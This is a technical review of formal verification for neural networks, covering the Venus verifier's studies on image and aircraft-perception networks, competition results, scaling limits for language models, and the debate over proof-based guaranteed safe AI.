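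So the defence works well for the two image networks, where a failure at a tiny radius is strong evidence of a defect, but it gives little reason to be reassured by a pass at the same radius. Mangal and colleagues have some indirect evidence linking local robustness to the safety of whole systems. More accurate vision networks have allowed stronger safety proofs, and networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are robust.

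Their paper is also awkward to cite in support of the Boeing studies, because they call work that only checks finished networks "overly narrow". They argue that certification is mainly useful during training, when developers can shape a network so that fast methods can verify it. That is sensible advice for a developer, but an assessor who receives a finished network from a supplier may only be able to check it as it is.

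### Changes of light, position and viewpoint

Kouvaros himself had objected to pixel distance three years before the first Boeing study. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) compared a handwritten digit with two altered copies, a brighter one at a distance of 17.16 from the original and one with random noise at 16.02. Any radius large enough to include the brighter copy also includes the noisy one, though the brighter copy is plainly the same digit and the noisy one may not be recognisable.

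Their alternative was to specify the transformation. Let T_d be a transformation with settings d, such as a shift by so many pixels, and let D be the allowed settings. The network f is robust for an image x₀ if

for all d in D, f(T_d(x₀)) = f(x₀).

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried this on a small digit network with 93% accuracy, using 100 images that it classified correctly. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, an early version of Venus gave a result for 63 images, and the network was not robust on any of them. For the smallest changes in brightness and contrast, Venus gave a result for all 100, and the network was robust on two. Adding over 10,000 transformed images to the training set raised a digit network's accuracy on such images only from 19% to 26%.

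Some of their figures can't be right. An image that is robust to shrinking by any factor from 2 to 9 must also be robust to shrinking by 2 or 3. Yet they report seven robust images for the wider range and none for the narrower one, where the three undecided images are too few to explain the gap. The network was clearly brittle, but the exact counts are unreliable.

The most recent extension covers movements of the camera. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, a collaboration between the aircraft company Joby Aviation and Safe Intelligence with Kouvaros as a co-author, study flat scenes such as road signs and runway markings. Two views of a flat surface are related by a matrix called a homography:

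H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

K describes the camera's optics, R and t give its rotation and change of position, and n and d give the direction and distance of the surface. The inverse of H maps each pixel in the new view to its matching place in the original photograph, so one can calculate the curve that the pixel's brightness follows as the camera turns. The method samples this curve and fits straight-line limits above and below it. It then uses the curve's maximum rate of change to move the limits outwards until the curve cannot cross them. Venus uses these limits to check the network.

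A network that classifies digits kept its answer on 76% of images when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1°, on 25% at 5° and on none at 10°. For traffic signs, Durand and colleagues could not prove robustness for any image under any of six kinds of movement, although 178 of the checks timed out. They also tested a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help pilots decide whether to continue an approach. Only 16% of the test images passed for movements of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of 1°.

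I find these results more informative about flying than the white-noise results, because an aircraft's camera moves by such amounts all the time. They still concern individual photographs, and the method ignores objects above the ground that hide part of the scene as the camera moves. The developers also had not trained the runway classifier for robustness, so its scores are little guide to what a better-trained network could achieve.

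### Networks that act on the world

An aircraft that lands itself is a closed-loop system. Verifying such a system is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps, so proofs cover only a fixed number. Kouvaros and his colleagues model these systems as agents in which a neural network handles perception and ordinary rules choose the action. They can then check, for example, whether a group of agents can reach a safe configuration within that number of steps.

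These questions also become mixed-integer linear programs. Each program has to represent the network's decision at every step, so it grows with the number of steps and the size of the network. To reduce the work, Kouvaros and his colleagues split the problem into possible sequences of events and check these in parallel. This often finds faults that occur within a few steps, but it helps less in proving that a long landing has no faults.

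Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) describe a further difficulty with cameras in a paper on automated landing. To follow the loop, a verifier needs a mathematical model of the image the camera will produce from each position, and such models are generally lacking. The homography method supplies a small part of such a model by calculating how the view of a flat runway changes as the camera moves, but it works only near the position where an existing photograph was taken.

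## From image networks to advanced AI: how far verification scales

In his 2023 overview, Kouvaros wrote that Venus had gone in four years from verifying networks with a few thousand nodes to verifying networks with millions. The first figure is right, since the image networks in the 2020 tests had 1,024 and 2,048 ReLUs. He lists three Boeing systems as examples of the larger networks, but only the key-point network, with 1.6 million non-linear units, comes close to that size.

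An almost 800-fold increase is still impressive, though Venus could resolve verification queries about brightness on that network far more easily than queries about white noise.

### The Audi study

Hashemi, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021), in *OSIP*, studied a network of intermediate size with support from an Audi research project. They trained a reduced version of the image classifier VGG16 to recognise German traffic signs. The reduced network has 290,304 ReLUs and, judging by the layer sizes they list, about 1.1 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 138 million in the original VGG16.

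OSIP is an incomplete method that returns "yes" or "unknown". Like the straight-line method in the worked example, it must choose a slope for the lower line around each unstable ReLU. Earlier tools chose each slope from that unit alone. OSIP chooses the slopes for a whole layer together to tighten the limits on the next layer. Doing this for every unit in the next layer would take too long, so in this study OSIP concentrated on the 200 units with the loosest limits.

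The researchers let every pixel vary independently in ten correctly classified images. At radius 0.001, OSIP proved nine of them robust, while ERAN, a leading tool at the time, proved five. At 0.0015, ERAN proved none and OSIP proved either five or seven, because the text and the table give different numbers. At 0.002, neither tool proved any. Each OSIP query took about 18.5 hours, roughly seven times as long as ERAN's. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest of these radii is about half a grey level.

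### Tracing limits backwards

By 2025 Kouvaros and his co-authors were working on making verification faster. Their paper on dynamic back-substitution starts with the two directions in which bound propagation can run. The forward method begins at the input and computes straight-line limits for each layer in turn. It is fast, but the limits get looser with every layer. Back-substitution begins at a unit deep in the network and writes its input in terms of the previous layer's outputs. It then replaces those outputs with their own limits in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the network's input is left. This gives tighter limits because terms that depend on the same earlier unit can cancel, but it is slower because every step multiplies large matrices.

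Kouvaros and colleagues noticed that the verifier can skip some of this work. Stable ReLUs need no enclosing lines, so the verifier can stop tracing a unit as soon as it establishes that the unit is stable.

To find out, it combines the unfinished calculation with the forward limits, which it already has. Suppose the tracing has gone back to a layer with outputs v₁, v₂ and so on, and has shown that the unit's input is at least

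c₀ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

The verifier replaces each v with its forward lower limit if its coefficient is positive, or its forward upper limit if the coefficient is negative. If the result can't fall below zero for any allowed input, the unit is always on. A matching calculation with upper limits finds units that are always off.

In the paper's example, one unit adds the outputs of two ReLUs. Neither output can be negative, so their sum can't be either, and the verifier drops the unit after a single step. The limits on the network's output are as tight as if the verifier had traced everything.

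The check also takes time, and it takes longer as the number of inputs grows. The verifier therefore first estimates how much time the check is likely to save, and skips it if it would take longer than that. Without this estimate, the time saved on one of the larger test networks at radius 0.0001 fell from 38% to 9%.

### The ResNet results

The large test networks were ResNet18 and ResNet34, two standard image classifiers with 11.7 million and 21.8 million parameters. The researchers used versions others had already trained, allowed only brightness changes, and ran 50 queries at each radius. In the table, "single pass" means bound propagation without splitting.

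| Radius | ResNet18 proved, single pass | ResNet18 proved, complete Venus | ResNet34 proved, single pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 38 | 38 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 39 | 39 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 34 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Complete Venus ran out of memory on five of the other queries, all at the smallest radius, and timed out on the rest, including 16 at radius 0.001. Splitting more than doubled the number of proofs at 0.001 and added none at any other radius. Kouvaros and colleagues report no complete runs on ResNet34.

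On ResNet18, the new method cut the time for a single pass by 38% to 39% at the two smallest radii and by 16% at 0.001. On ResNet34, the savings at the same three radii were 35%, 24% and 5%. At 0.01, where no proof was found for either network, they were 1% to 2%. The method saves the least time on the hardest queries because few units are stable at a large radius. For the complete runs on ResNet18, the savings calculated from the recorded times are 25%, 19% and 5% at the three smaller radii, but the percentages printed beside those times are 27%, 7% and 3%.

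The paper doesn't state the pixel scale. If values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels and 0.001 is a quarter of one. These networks normally receive images that have been rescaled further, and if the radii apply to the rescaled values, they are only about a quarter as large in grey levels.

Even on the more generous reading, only five ordinary digital photographs lie within the largest radius: the original and the copies that are one or two levels brighter or darker. Only the original lies within 0.001. For ordinary photographs, a few seconds of testing the network would answer the question on which Venus timed out. A proof would also cover the brightness values in between, which matter if a camera records more than 256 levels.

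### Why parameter counts mislead

A brightness change varies only one number, so its range is easy to divide into smaller ones, however large the network is. The range for radius 0.001 can be divided into ten, each as wide as the range for radius 0.0001. A single pass proved all 50 ResNet34 queries at 0.0001 and none at 0.001, but ten passes per image, one for each smaller range, would probably prove many of them at 0.001. White noise on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels varies 150,528 numbers, far too many to divide this way.

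The number of unstable units also affects how hard a network is to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems called Relusplitter, whose designers rewrite a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable units. This makes the specification harder to check without changing whether it is true.

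The other problems in the competition show how loosely size and difficulty are connected:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The lattice networks are artificial, their structure suits verification, and most of their parameters are zero. Some VGG16 specifications allow only a single pixel to change. A problem can appear in the table even if no tool solved it.

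### The state of the art

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets, with a total of 3,618 queries. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in both years. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Venus did not take part that year, but Elena Botoeva, first author of the 2020 Venus paper, and a colleague entered a new verifier called Bright, which came seventh.

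*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes one component of the 2025 winner. Whenever the verifier splits on a unit, it adds a linear constraint that rules out part of the input region. Clip-and-Verify shrinks the region to match and updates the limits in every layer. It reuses the straight lines from the first pass, so an update can take 0.3 seconds where a full recalculation would take 10. In the researchers' tests, a round of calculations took 0.0028 seconds with their routine and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, the solver that Venus relies on.

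Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of cases by 96% on some problems, but it has the same limitation as Venus's dependency analysis. If each additional unstable unit doubles the number of cases, five more units are enough to undo that reduction.

Changing the network can help more than changing the verifier. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. One network classified 66% of 10,000 small colour test photographs correctly, with proof that its answer would stay the same if every pixel varied by up to two grey levels. Neither the Audi study nor the Boeing studies managed to verify white noise like this, at a radius that contains other photographs. The training made the network less accurate, with 84% of unaltered images classified correctly. At eight grey levels, the best network was provably right on 35% of images, and its accuracy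 on unaltered images fell to 57%.

### Transformers and text

Language models use the transformer architecture, which is harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU network. Its attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input and contain several other non-linear operations. The two vision transformers in the competition have two and three layers. Their designers kept them small and replaced one standard type of layer to make verification practical. They classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The verification queries allow each pixel to change by one grey level.

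The text classifier avoids the problem in a different way. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. One version of the task is to detect when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. The designers rewrote each sentence in ways that should preserve its meaning, by changing letters, words or the whole phrasing. They then drew the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and the verifier has to show that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

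This gives a radius-like specification for text, but the proof doesn't cover the language model itself. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and much of the box probably corresponds to no sentence. The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger systems, which seems sensible.

Current language models are much larger. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that its model Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Faster hardware alone won't close this gap if the number of cases grows exponentially.

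One response is to accept a weaker guarantee. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) added a probabilistic mode to their verifier for networks too large for exact analysis. It runs the network on a sample of inputs and calculates limits that should hold with a stated probability. The computation required depends on how long the network takes to run, whatever its architecture, so the approach could in principle extend to very large models. But the probability applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, so it doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses deliberately.

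Safe Intelligence has gone further in this direction with Spec27, which relies on generated tests. Bound propagation needs the weights of every layer, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through the internet, even a small one. Safe Intelligence sells verification and would have strong reason to offer it for language models if it could. Its choice of testing is good evidence that today's methods can't verify them, but weak evidence about what later methods could verify.

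### Guarantees for advanced AI

The AAAI conference published the back-substitution paper by Kouvaros and colleagues in its AI alignment track, although all the experiments are on image networks. The debate over whether formal proof could protect people from much more capable systems is not about Kouvaros's work.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues argue for using proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose combining a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification that defines the acceptable outcomes. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification according to the model.

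Andrew Dickson, who wrote a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has worked on safety at Anthropic, doubt that this can work for advanced AI. Between them, they object that nobody has an adequate model of the world, nobody can formally define harm, and the systems are too large to verify. The first two objections are closely related. For example, proving that an AI's instructions to a chemistry laboratory are harmless would require both a model of what the products do inside a human body and a definition of which effects are harmful.

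Supporters of guaranteed safe AI could answer the objection about size by verifying the network's outputs instead of the network itself, or by verifying a gatekeeper that blocks any action it cannot show to be safe. If an AI proposes a schedule for a power grid, a program can check the schedule against the grid's equations, however large the network is. I think this is a good answer to the objection about size, but the checker still needs the equations and the grid's limits.

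Such specifications exist for some machines. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses networks that predict how to run a power grid. The specifications limit how far a prediction may violate the power balance or exceed what the lines, generators and voltages allow. Another set requires a verifier to establish that controllers are safe for every state within fixed bounds. This is much broader than a neighbourhood of one photograph, but each state consists of only two to six numbers.

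The competition also includes a problem that clearly shows the difficulty with world models. The task is to keep a small drone stable, but the model of the drone's flight is itself a neural network, trained to imitate the real equations. A proof of stability applies to that network, and to an actual drone only as far as the two agree. For an AI agent that writes software and deals with people, there is no comparable model to start from. Advocates hope that AI will help to build the models and proofs. Vibecheck's second place gives some support to the idea that AI can help with the tools, but it doesn't show whether anyone can write down a definition of harm.

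Kouvaros instead analyses the network itself, and for local robustness he needs no model of the world beyond a set of altered inputs. A time-out on ResNet18 is therefore not evidence that an AI's outputs cannot be checked, and a reliable gatekeeper would not show that the network behind it is robust. His closed-loop work comes closest to the guaranteed-safe proposal because it models a network together with its surroundings, but the researchers specify the rules those surroundings follow.
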